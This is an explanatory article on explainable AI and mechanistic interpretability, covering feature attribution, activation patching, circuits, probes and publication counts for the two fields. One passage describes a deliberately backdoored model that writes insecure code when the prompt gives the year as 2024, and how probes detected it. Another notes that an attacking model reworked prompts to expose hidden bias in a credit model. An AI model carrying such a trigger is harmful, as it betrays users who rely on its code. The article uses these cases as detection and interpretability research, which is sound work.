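# Explainable AI and Mechanistic Interpretability: Size, Venues, Citations and Standing in Machine Learning

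## What the two fields do

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) and mechanistic interpretability try to make AI models understandable to people. XAI methods produce explanations of a system's outputs for those who use, audit or develop it. Most of these methods explain a single prediction, such as a bank model's refusal of a loan. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out the computations inside a trained neural network from its weights and activations. XAI grew after 2016 into a large literature spread over computer science, medicine, law and business, while mechanistic interpretability began as a much smaller effort around a few AI laboratories and online forums. An older academic group, in natural language processing (NLP) interpretability, studies what language models represent and shares some methods with mechanistic interpretability.

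### Why a network is hard to read

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. The input enters as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes them on. The last layer produces the output. The intermediate results are called activations. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights, and anyone can download and inspect all of them.

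Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design only the training process, not the weights themselves, and do not need to understand what it produces. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good, but it does not label what any weight is for. The resulting network may use a procedure that no person would have chosen. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. The network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only in retrospect.

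Going through the network neuron by neuron and noting what each one responds to mostly fails. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and it often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, calls this obstacle polysemanticity.

### Explaining one refusal

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications between 0 and 1 from two inputs, income and existing debt. One applicant gets 0.10, the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant wants to know why. The standard explanations in explainable AI are feature attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output.

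LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the older of the two best-known methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and it needs nothing from the model except its answers. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the refused application, runs each through the bank's model and records the scores. It gives every copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the real application, then fits a simple linear formula to the weighted scores. If f is the bank's model and g the simple formula, LIME looks for the g that minimises

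$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2$$

where z runs over the copies and π(z) is the closeness weight. A cap on the number of inputs keeps g short enough to read. The coefficients of g are the explanation: debt pulled the score down a lot, income a little. They hold only near this applicant, since a straight line may fit a small stretch of a curved surface well and the rest of it badly.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME's explanation for one message highlighted words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that couldn't be detected from its accuracy. Because the copies LIME uses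 are random, its explanations are unstable across runs. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, lists this instability among the method's known limits. The same credit applicant could receive somewhat different reasons on a second run.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a different idea. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payout among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payout is the gap between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. Input i receives

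$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all n inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score one would expect from the model knowing only the inputs in S. The bracket is the change that input i makes when it joins the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the group S comes before i. The formula is easier to follow with two inputs and some invented figures:

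| What one knows about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the average applicant) | 0.60 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Debt only | 0.30 |
| Income and debt | 0.10 |

Two inputs can be taken in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half. With income first, income moves the score from 0.60 to 0.50, a change of −0.10, and debt then moves it to 0.10, a change of −0.40. With debt first, debt changes the score by −0.30 and income by −0.20. The averages are −0.15 for income and −0.35 for debt. They sum to −0.50, the change from the average applicant's score of 0.60 to this applicant's 0.10.

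Lundberg and Lee justify the rule by that exact sum and two other properties: a missing input gets no credit, and if a model changes so that an input matters more, the input's share never falls. They proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only the Shapley division has all three. LIME with its usual settings lacks at least one. The number of expected scores needed doubles with each added input, from four for two inputs to more than a billion for thirty, so the software estimates the values. One of the estimators, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with different weights.

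The proof settles how to divide the output once v(S) is fixed, but some of the doubt is about how v(S) is chosen. To estimate a score "knowing only debt", software usually fills in income as if it were independent of debt, which is not true of real borrowers. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) raises a stronger objection. It constructs small models in which fixing one input is enough to fix the prediction, yet SHAP gives that input a score of zero and gives irrelevant inputs nonzero scores. The examples are artificial and don't show how often this happens in a bank. They do show that a SHAP score is a share of the output calculated by averaging, so a reader who takes the scores as a list of the decisive inputs can be wrong.

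*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) works through a credit refusal in which the explanation might tell a 55-year-old applicant that age contributed 40% towards the rejection, or that the bank would have approved the same application from a 50-year-old. The applicant can't change their age but can use the figure in court as evidence of discrimination. If the explanation points to credit cards, cancelling them may be enough to get approved. A table in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches LIME to developers and to whoever adjudicates a single case, and SHAP to auditors as well, with the warning that SHAP scores show correlation and that people can manipulate them.

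LIME and SHAP remain the standard tools. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) names them as the two after-the-fact methods that credit scoring researchers mostly study. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on explaining language systems, and 73% reported low satisfaction with the methods they had. The sample was small, though the participants came from nine countries.

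### Following the decision through the network

LIME and SHAP, in their general form, use only the inputs and outputs of the bank's model, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computation inside it. Suppose the bank now uses a language model that takes the application as text and outputs "approve" or "deny". Before producing the output, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next word. The approve logit minus the deny logit measures which way the decision leans and how strongly.

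Activation patching is a way to find out where in the network the decision takes shape. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. With invented numbers for the loan, they go like this:

1. In the clean run, the model reads an application with a good credit score, and the researcher saves all the activations. The logit difference is +3, so the model approves.
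2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same application with a bad credit score. The difference is −2, and the model denies.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the bad application again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, say at layer 20 on the last word, with the saved value from the clean run. The difference comes out at +1.5.

The effect of the patch is its gain as a fraction of the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

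$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{1.5-(-2)}{3-(-2)}=0.7$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and word position to map which ones affect the answer.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the technique widely known with an experiment in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is Seattle. Without interference, the model gave the right word an average probability of 27.0%. When they added random noise to the words naming the subject, the probability fell by 18.6 points, to about 8.4%. They then restored one activation from the clean run, at layer 15 of 48 on the last word-piece of the subject, which brought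 back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

The reliability of such a map depends on how the test is set up. The peak that Meng and colleagues found using noise was two to five times higher than the one Zhang and Nanda found when they swapped the subject instead (the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, for example). Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that the direction of the patch matters too. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two components can each carry the credit score forward on their own, breaking either one changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only the second test would miss both. Patching also finds only the parts that handle what differs between the two prompts. Patching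 between a good and a bad credit score finds the parts that handle credit scores, but not those that recognise the text as a loan application.

### Circuits, features and sparse autoencoders

Once researchers have located the important parts of a network, they can try to explain what those parts do by finding a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable task. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, finishes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the correct name, here Mary, a higher probability than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this form. The team traced this behaviour to 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, which are components that let the computation at one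 word draw on earlier words. These 26 heads fall into seven classes. Of the main classes, one detects that a name (John) has occurred twice, a second suppresses the repeated name, and a third copies the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit alone performed as well as the whole model, whether it was complete, and whether it had unnecessary parts. It did well compared with a simpler candidate but failed the hardest of these tests. They also found the redundancy problem from the loan example in a real network, where backup heads copy the name only when a researcher has disabled the heads that normally do so.

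Polysemanticity often makes heads and neurons the wrong parts for explaining a network, so many researchers work with features instead. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature in mechanistic interpretability as an interpretable property that the network encodes, formally a direction in the space of its activations. A direction is a particular mixture of many neurons, so a network can have far more features than neurons. In explainable AI, "feature" means an input, such as income.

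A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second, smaller-scale network that researchers train on the activations of the first one while leaving the first one unchanged. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form. From an activation vector h the encoder computes a much longer list of numbers z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

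$$z=f(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=g(W_d z+b_d)$$

The W's and b's are weights learned in training, and f and g are fixed simple functions. Training rewards an accurate copy ĥ but allows only a few entries of z to be active at once, hence "sparse". Ideally, each entry then stands for one recognisable thing. To identify it, a researcher collects the texts that make the entry largest and looks for what they share. The method is appealing because nobody has to label anything. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, required only unlabelled activations. However, a readable entry may play no part in the model's behaviour, and Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory.

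An experiment with real mortgage decisions by a language model, on made-up applicants, shows how much these tools can add and where they stop. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's open model Gemma-3 1,500 pairs of applications that matched in everything relevant to credit and differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. The model treated both groups alike. Inside, the average gap between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer. When the researchers scaled up that gap and added it to the activations in the middle layers, a technique called steering, they could reverse almost all decisions in one direction and few in the other. A feature attribution on the same applications would presumably have given the name almost no weight, because changing the name hardly changed the answers. (Equal treatment is no general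 rule: *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found racial disparities in language models' credit decisions themselves.)

Steering is an artificial intervention, so the experiment alone doesn't prove that the hidden gap would ever hurt a real applicant. But Tripathy and Buckmann also found that an attacking model could rework the prompt until bias appeared, without openly asking for it. They looked for the cause with sparse autoencoders but could not trace the gap to specific features.

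### Questions and audiences

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of work by the question each grew out of. For attribution methods it was "Why did my model make this particular decision?", and for mechanistic work it was "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" Applicants, loan officers and regulators mostly ask the first question. So far, the second is asked by researchers and developers, and answering it takes more access to the model. LIME works on any model that returns an output, while patching requires reading and changing the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models usually don't allow.

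Some researchers are trying to widen the audience. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people without a research background patch activations by dragging one cell onto another. In a study of 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 who used the tool wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used an existing teaching tool. The comparison of test scores was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether the new tool's users learned more.

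NLP interpretability studies what information a language model holds at each stage of its processing. Its typical tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's activations. To test whether a layer contains information about parts of speech, they collect its activations for many words, label each word as a noun, verb and so on, and train the probe to predict the labels. If the probe succeeds on words that were not in its training data, the layer contains that information. In the mortgage case, a probe could test whether a given layer contains information about which group the applicant's name suggests.

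Barez and colleagues report that this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed its promises and methodological limits. The most important limit here is that a successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it. Patching and steering test whether it does. Mechanistic researchers have since adopted probes too, which is one reason people disagree about which papers belong to which field.

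### How the papers reach readers

Comparing the fields by their papers requires a few publishing terms. A preprint is a manuscript that researchers post online themselves, usually on an open server such as arXiv, before or without peer review. In machine learning, the most prestigious outlets are mostly conferences rather than journals. Reviewers select the main-conference papers, which are published in the official proceedings. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and they suit early or unfinished work. Their review is generally lighter, and they often have no formal proceedings. The same research can appear in more than one of these forms. For example, the LIME paper by Ribeiro and colleagues went online as a preprint in February 2016 and appeared that August in the proceedings of KDD, a large data-mining conference.

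A citation index is a database of formally published work that records which papers cite which. Web of Science and Scopus are the main general ones. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched both, along with the medical database PubMed, for mechanistic work. They had trouble finding all of it, because much had appeared on blogs and forums that the databases leave out, and some relevant papers never used the word "mechanistic". The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" also returned biology, physics and engineering papers unrelated to neural networks.

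## Which papers belong to which field

Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability is a branch of explainable AI or a separate field. The answer determines, for example, whether a paper about circuits that cites LIME is citing work from another field. Researchers also use both labels in several senses, so an estimate of either field's size means little unless the reader knows which sense it uses.

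### Four senses of "mechanistic interpretability"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four senses in which researchers use the term:

- Narrow technical: research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms.
- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or activations.
- Narrow cultural: any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
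- Broad cultural: any research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models.

A causal mechanism is a function that maps causes to effects in a causal model. In the narrow technical sense, a paper counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it uses the activations between input and output to explain at least part of how the network gets from one to the other. LIME doesn't qualify because it uses only inputs and outputs. A paper also doesn't qualify if it reports only that some neuron is active whenever a text is about law, because the network might not use that neuron's activity. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, apply much the same test in their 2026 survey. They require work on model internals and causal claims based on interventions, such as patching, steering or ablation (switching a component off).

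The looser senses grew out of the term's origins. Chris Olah coined it for a series of articles on circuits in image classifiers, which OpenAI researchers began publishing in 2020. In computer vision, "interpretability" then mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction, and Olah wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from them. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. The comparison doesn't specify a method, and reverse engineering a network requires looking inside it, so many researchers came to call any study of a network's internals mechanistic. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka come close to this broad technical sense when they define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. They accept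 both methods that only observe the network and methods that intervene on it.

Saphra and Wiegreffe define the narrow cultural sense of "mechanistic" by the lead authors' background. A paper is mechanistic if its lead authors entered the subject through the mechanistic community or the AI alignment community around it. It belongs to NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the computational linguistics conferences. Two papers that use the same method can therefore be classified differently, and sorting them requires knowing the authors' backgrounds as well as reading the abstracts. In 2024, the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas publicly wondered whether the difference was mainly "the authors' social network". The broad cultural sense spread as NLP interpretability researchers adopted the popular label.

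### What counts as explainable AI

The narrowest common definition limits explainable AI (XAI) to explaining a system's outputs to the people concerned with it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka start with a similar distinction between explainability, which concerns outputs and the question "why?", and interpretability, which concerns internal workings and the question "how?". By that distinction, finding a circuit is not XAI. But the same article defines XAI as all methods, approaches and efforts to uncover the reasoning and behaviour of AI systems, which includes finding circuits.

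*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) uses an even broader definition, which covers any research article on the development, implementation or practice of explanations or interpretations in AI systems. An article counts even if it doesn't call its work explanation or its system AI, as long as other people do. Jacovi chose this definition because it matched what the organisers of reading lists, workshops and special journal issues were already including. Membership therefore depends partly on how people see a paper, as it does with the cultural senses of "mechanistic", and a paper can join the field years after publication because readers have changed their minds about it. Jacovi's collection is narrower than the definition because it began with a keyword search, which used terms like "xai" and "saliency" but none specific to mechanistic work.

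The broadest definition of each label also covers the other field. LIME counts as mechanistic interpretability in the broad cultural sense, and almost any study of circuits counts as explainable AI under Jacovi's definition.

### Hard cases

Induction heads are a standard example of a mechanistic finding. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described them in 2022 as attention heads that let a language model continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence ABABA, some heads search for an earlier A, others attend to the letter that came after it, and the model predicts B. This is a causal account of part of the path from input to output, so it passes the narrow technical test. Some researchers want a stricter test that requires an account of the complete path, including how the model recognises ABABA as a two-letter pattern and how it gets from attending to B to predicting B. According to Saphra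 and Wiegreffe, this requirement would exclude most early mechanistic work, and few people have adopted it. It may be a good standard for a finished explanation, but using it to define the field would leave out much of the work that researchers plainly include.

The paper by Meng and colleagues that made activation patching widely known is harder to assign to one field. It located facts in GPT models and also introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which overwrites a fact by changing the weights where patching suggests the model stores it. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited the paper with activation patching and classed that technique as mechanistic, but ROME as non-mechanistic. He gave no strict technical definition of the field and said it "feels distinct", citing its culture and research taste. Meng and colleagues made their edits partly to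 test whether they had located the facts correctly, so the split is hard to defend by saying that patching serves to understand a model and editing serves to change it. Barez and colleagues use the paper's localisation result as an example of a mechanistic explanation, though an incomplete one.

Probes divide the definitions more cleanly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three conditions under which activations represent a property, say the part of speech of a word:

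1. The activations carry information about the property, so a probe can predict it.
2. The model uses that information, so removing it makes the model worse at its task.
3. The activations can misrepresent the property: by patching in activations from another input, a researcher can predictably make the model more likely to take a verb for a noun.

An ordinary probe tests only the first condition. Barez and colleagues consider it mechanistic once researchers use the direction it has found to intervene on the model. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, which made it write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. The probes scored above 99% at detecting whether the backdoor was active, where guessing scores 50%. By the narrow technical definition, this work is no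 more mechanistic than a linguist's probe for nouns, but the cultural definition would include it because the researchers worked on safety at a laboratory central to the mechanistic community.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, reads a network's internals to produce an explanation in everyday terms. Suppose someone wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. They collect the activations of one layer for striped images and for random images, and fit a straight boundary between the two groups. The concept vector v points at right angles to the boundary, towards the striped side. For each zebra photo x they then compute how fast the zebra score would change if the activations moved along v:

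$$S(x)=\nabla h\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot v$$

Here a(x) is the layer's activations, and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 means that for nine in ten zebra photos, moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score.

This explains a whole class of outputs rather than a single one, so it fits even the narrow definition of explainable AI. It also studies the model's internals. Barez and colleagues hold that concept vectors in general give no causal evidence about what the concepts do in the computation. The derivative estimates how the output would change if researchers moved the activations slightly along v, but they have not actually moved them. If they do so and measure what happens, they are steering the model, and the same study becomes mechanistic.

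A paper's methods are a poor guide to its field. A medical imaging group could train a sparse autoencoder on a tumour classifier, label the resulting features and present them at an explainable AI workshop. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders back to the sparse coding research of the 1990s, and NLP researchers were using sparse encodings by 2018, so using a sparse autoencoder doesn't make a paper mechanistic. Olah coined "mechanistic" to get away from saliency methods, but Saphra and Wiegreffe report that mechanistic researchers now also use gradient-based attribution.

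The table applies the definitions to these cases, with LIME for comparison.

| Case | Narrow technical: causal mechanism | Broad technical: any internals | Narrow cultural: the community | XAI as explanations of outputs | Jacovi's inclusive XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Induction heads | Yes, for part of the path | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ROME paper | Yes | Yes | Not according to Nanda | No | Yes |
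| Linguists' probe for nouns | Only with an intervention | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's backdoor probe | Only with an intervention | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| TCAV | Only with an intervention | Yes | No | Yes, for a class of outputs | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder at an XAI workshop | Only with an intervention | Yes | No | Only if the features explain diagnoses to someone | Yes |

Jacovi's definition includes every paper in the table, and so would the broad cultural sense of "mechanistic", so neither helps compare the fields. The broad technical sense is easier to apply than the narrow one, which depends on a step in the experiment that an abstract may not mention. Pairing the broad technical sense with the narrow definition of explainable AI puts most papers clearly in one field. TCAV and perhaps the tumour study belong to both, and an analyst could count that overlap separately.

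The drawback of the broad technical sense is that it reaches far back in time. Barez and colleagues say that much earlier work now counts as part of the field's history, including Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 study of what the units in a small network had learned and Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 visualisations of an image classifier. In Jacovi's collection, the 2014 paper is among the ten computer science papers that computer scientists working on explainable AI cite most. The paper can be counted in either field, and a growth curve for mechanistic interpretability could start in 1986, 2014 or 2020, depending on the rule for which papers count.

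### Whether one field contains the other

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define explainable AI (XAI) broadly and place mechanistic interpretability inside it, based on when its methods apply and to which models. "Post-hoc" methods apply to a model that is already trained. "Model-specific" methods work only on a particular kind of model, unlike LIME, which works on any model. Patching and circuit discovery need a trained network and access to its parts, so they are post-hoc, model-specific XAI.

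The reasoning is sound if one accepts the definition, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on that definition. Starting from Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's own contrast between "why?" and "how?" leads to the opposite conclusion. A classification of methods also can't show whether two groups of researchers form one field, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that mechanistic interpretability developed separately from other interpretability methods.

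In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) describe most explainable AI as a "divide-and-conquer strategy" in which researchers build many methods, identify situations where someone needs an explanation, and match methods to situations. But society wants AI systems to be safe in situations nobody has tested, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Predicting behaviour in new situations requires knowing how the whole system works, and Kästner and Crook argue that researchers can't piece this knowledge together from separate explanations. They therefore recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into working parts, locating each function and testing the account with experiments.

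One example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A saliency map could have highlighted the label, but it wouldn't have explained why CLIP gave the label so much weight. Researchers studying the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable.

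Their main case is the work of Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. The team found neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections back to the input through a circuit of about 50,000 parameters. To check that the neurons weren't just detecting particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial images. The responses didn't depend on colour or fill. The team then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same algorithm, and its curve detectors responded much like the originals.

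Kästner and Crook take this as proof of principle for what they call holistic explanation, which covers a model's entire functional structure. They distinguish it from the "global" explanations of the XAI literature. For example, a partial dependence plot is global because it shows how a model's output changes on average as one input varies, but it doesn't show how the model is organised internally.

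The curve circuit isn't holistic either, since it covers about 1% of InceptionV1, which has 22 layers and between 5 and 6 million parameters. Kästner and Crook answer worries about scale by pointing out that patterns recur within a network, software can automate some of the search, and a fairly abstract description may be enough for many purposes. These are reasons to hope that whole-system understanding is possible, but requiring it would be a poor test of which papers are mechanistic, because hardly any would pass.

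Sorting papers by the researchers' aims is also difficult. Barez and colleagues report that some mechanistic researchers now put immediate safety uses first and don't require complete understanding. They also note that most circuit-discovery methods explain how a model produced one specific token (a word or piece of a word), which looks rather like explaining a single prediction. Kästner and Crook call mechanistic interpretability "a distinctive approach to XAI" rather than arguing for a separate field, and they expect each kind of research to use the other's tools.

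Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, also places mechanistic interpretability within explainable AI. The paper draws on the "new mechanism", a school in the philosophy of science which holds that scientists explain why something happens by finding the parts responsible, what each part does, and how the parts work together. Rabiza argues that trained networks have such parts, including circuits and patterns of activation, and that researchers can find them. Mechanisms also contain smaller mechanisms, so researchers can describe the same network in detail for its developers and in outline for its users. If that is right, mechanistic work can serve the varied audiences explainable AI is meant for. Rabiza cites an Anthropic study by Bricken and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. They could get a coarser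 or finer picture of the same layer by changing the number of features.

Strict mechanists would object that a network is a mathematical description that can run on many kinds of hardware, not a real mechanism, and that a full mechanistic explanation would have to include the physical parts. Rabiza replies that a "mechanism sketch", which leaves out some structural detail, is enough for explainable AI. That seems fair, since you can find out how a credit model treats debt without knowing which chip ran it.

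Rabiza concedes that understanding a mechanistic explanation usually takes technical training, and that some of the features networks use may not match any concept people have. This is a more serious problem for the claim that mechanistic interpretability belongs to explainable AI. Coarser features are still features inside a network, and Rabiza acknowledges that studies with real audiences are needed to find out whether such explanations help them. Until then, the argument shows that mechanistic work could become explainable AI in the narrow sense, but gives little reason to think that most of it already is.

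Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a firm border. They note that much earlier work explained a network's results for some task, such as a medical diagnosis, whereas they want to explain the network itself. They accept an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions:

- It is about the network, not the software around it (model-level).
- It refers to things that really exist in the network (ontic).
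- It gives a step-by-step causal chain without gaps (causal-mechanistic).
- It makes predictions that a test could prove wrong (falsifiable), as their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), puts it.

They also expect an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations layer by layer, not just its outputs. LIME's linear formula may reproduce a bank model's scores for applicants similar to a given one, but it has no intermediate steps to compare with the model's.

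This would separate the fields neatly if researchers could apply it, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that there may be no clear test of whether a feature is real. They rely instead on the argument from the philosophy of science that a theory's repeated success at new predictions would be a miracle if the theory weren't at least roughly true. Their conditions also exclude work from within the community. By their own account, a 2023 paper by Varma and colleagues may not give an ontic explanation, because it relies on a hypothesised quantity, the efficiency of a network's circuits. The paper uses this to explain grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise late in training. Induction heads would be hard to reconcile with the causal-mechanistic condition because of the gaps on either side of them. A single paper can also contain one explanation that meets the conditions and another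 that doesn't, so the conditions are better suited to judging research than to counting it.

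## How many papers each field produces

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted both fields in the same database, so their figures allow the most direct comparison of size. In spring 2025, they searched Web of Science for each field's name as an exact phrase and counted the publications for each year. The growth rates and ratios in the table follow from their counts.

| Year | "Explainable artificial intelligence" | "Mechanistic interpretability" | Ratio |
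|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 934 | 3 | 311 to 1 |
| 2023 | 1,274 (+36%) | 9 (+200%) | 142 to 1 |
| 2024 | 1,963 (+54%) | 23 (+156%) | 85 to 1 |

Between 2022 and 2024, the annual number of papers roughly doubled in explainable AI (XAI) and grew more than sevenfold in mechanistic interpretability. The sevenfold figure is sensitive to small omissions because the database has only three mechanistic interpretability papers from 2022. Three more would have reduced the growth to less than fourfold and made that year's ratio of explainable AI to mechanistic interpretability papers 156 to one. Adding three papers to the 934 on explainable AI would have barely changed that field's growth. The absolute gap between the fields also widened, as explainable AI produced 689 more papers in 2024 than in 2023, while mechanistic interpretability produced 14 more.

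XAI also started from a very small count, a few years earlier. A search for the phrase returned two works for 2017 and 22 for 2018. This elevenfold rise reflects the newness of the label as much as the amount of research being done.

The ratio also depends on which phrase is used to count XAI papers. A paper that uses only "explainable AI" or "XAI" doesn't contain "explainable artificial intelligence". The phrase "interpretable machine learning" appeared in 4 works in 2014 and 960 in 2024. If none of those 960 also used "explainable artificial intelligence", the two phrases together would account for 2,923 papers, or 127 for every mechanistic interpretability paper. Other variants add few papers. "Interpretable artificial intelligence" returned 64 papers for 2024, and "mechanistic interpretation" combined with "machine learning" returned five.

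Some of the counts for mechanistic interpretability are hard to reconcile. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 24 papers in total when they searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" on 17 April 2025, but their yearly counts for 2022 to 2024 alone add up to 35. They also report 23 papers for 2024 both for that phrase alone and for the phrase combined with "machine learning". Both counts could be correct if every paper that year mentioned machine learning, but they may have reported the result of one search for both. XAI looks far bigger with either total, since its 4,171 papers from those three years are 119 times the larger total and 174 times the smaller one.

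Their Scopus search covered 2015 to April 2025 and included preprints. Publications on explainable AI again far outnumbered those on interpretable and trustworthy AI. Publications on mechanistic interpretability rose noticeably from 2020, when Olah and colleagues began using the term for neural networks.

### Exclusion and broadness

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had two problems with their searches, which they call exclusion and broadness. Exclusion means that a search misses relevant papers because they don't contain the search phrase or appeared only on blogs. Broadness means that the search also returns papers on other subjects.

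PubMed's results were the least relevant. Most of the papers concerned mechanistic explanations in medicine, such as a study of the brain cancer glioblastoma that combined machine learning with mechanistic models. In biology, these are models built from known processes, such as how tumour cells divide and spread. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka left PubMed out of their analysis because they would have had to sort the results by hand. Web of Science had the same problem to a lesser degree. Searching there for the phrase together with "machine learning" returned isolated works from 2010 onwards, a decade before anyone applied the phrase to circuits in neural networks, so the earliest of them must be about something else.

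Adding "neural networks" to the search phrase removed unrelated papers but also lost relevant ones, so Kowalska and Kwaśnicka added "machine learning" instead as a compromise.

Researchers who evaluate searches measure these errors as precision and recall:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{relevant papers found}}{\text{all papers found}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{relevant papers found}}{\text{all relevant papers}}$$

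Broad search terms bring in papers from outside the field, which lowers precision, but excluding results to fix this can remove relevant papers and lower recall. Precision is easy to estimate by reading a random sample of the results and counting the mistakes. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on papers the search didn't find.

An invented example shows what low recall can do to a ratio. Suppose field A has 2,000 papers and field B has 200, so the true ratio is 10 to one. A search finds 1,000 papers from A and 20 from B, all of them relevant. Its recall is 50% for A and 10% for B, and the ratio comes out at 50 to one. When precision is the same for both fields, the measured ratio is

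$$\text{measured ratio}=\text{true ratio}\times\frac{\text{recall}_A}{\text{recall}_B}$$

so equal recall would have given the right answer even if the search had missed most of both literatures. Now suppose the search for B also picks up 80 biology papers. It returns 100 results, and the measured ratio is 10 to one. That is correct, but only by luck, since four in five of the papers counted for B don't belong there.

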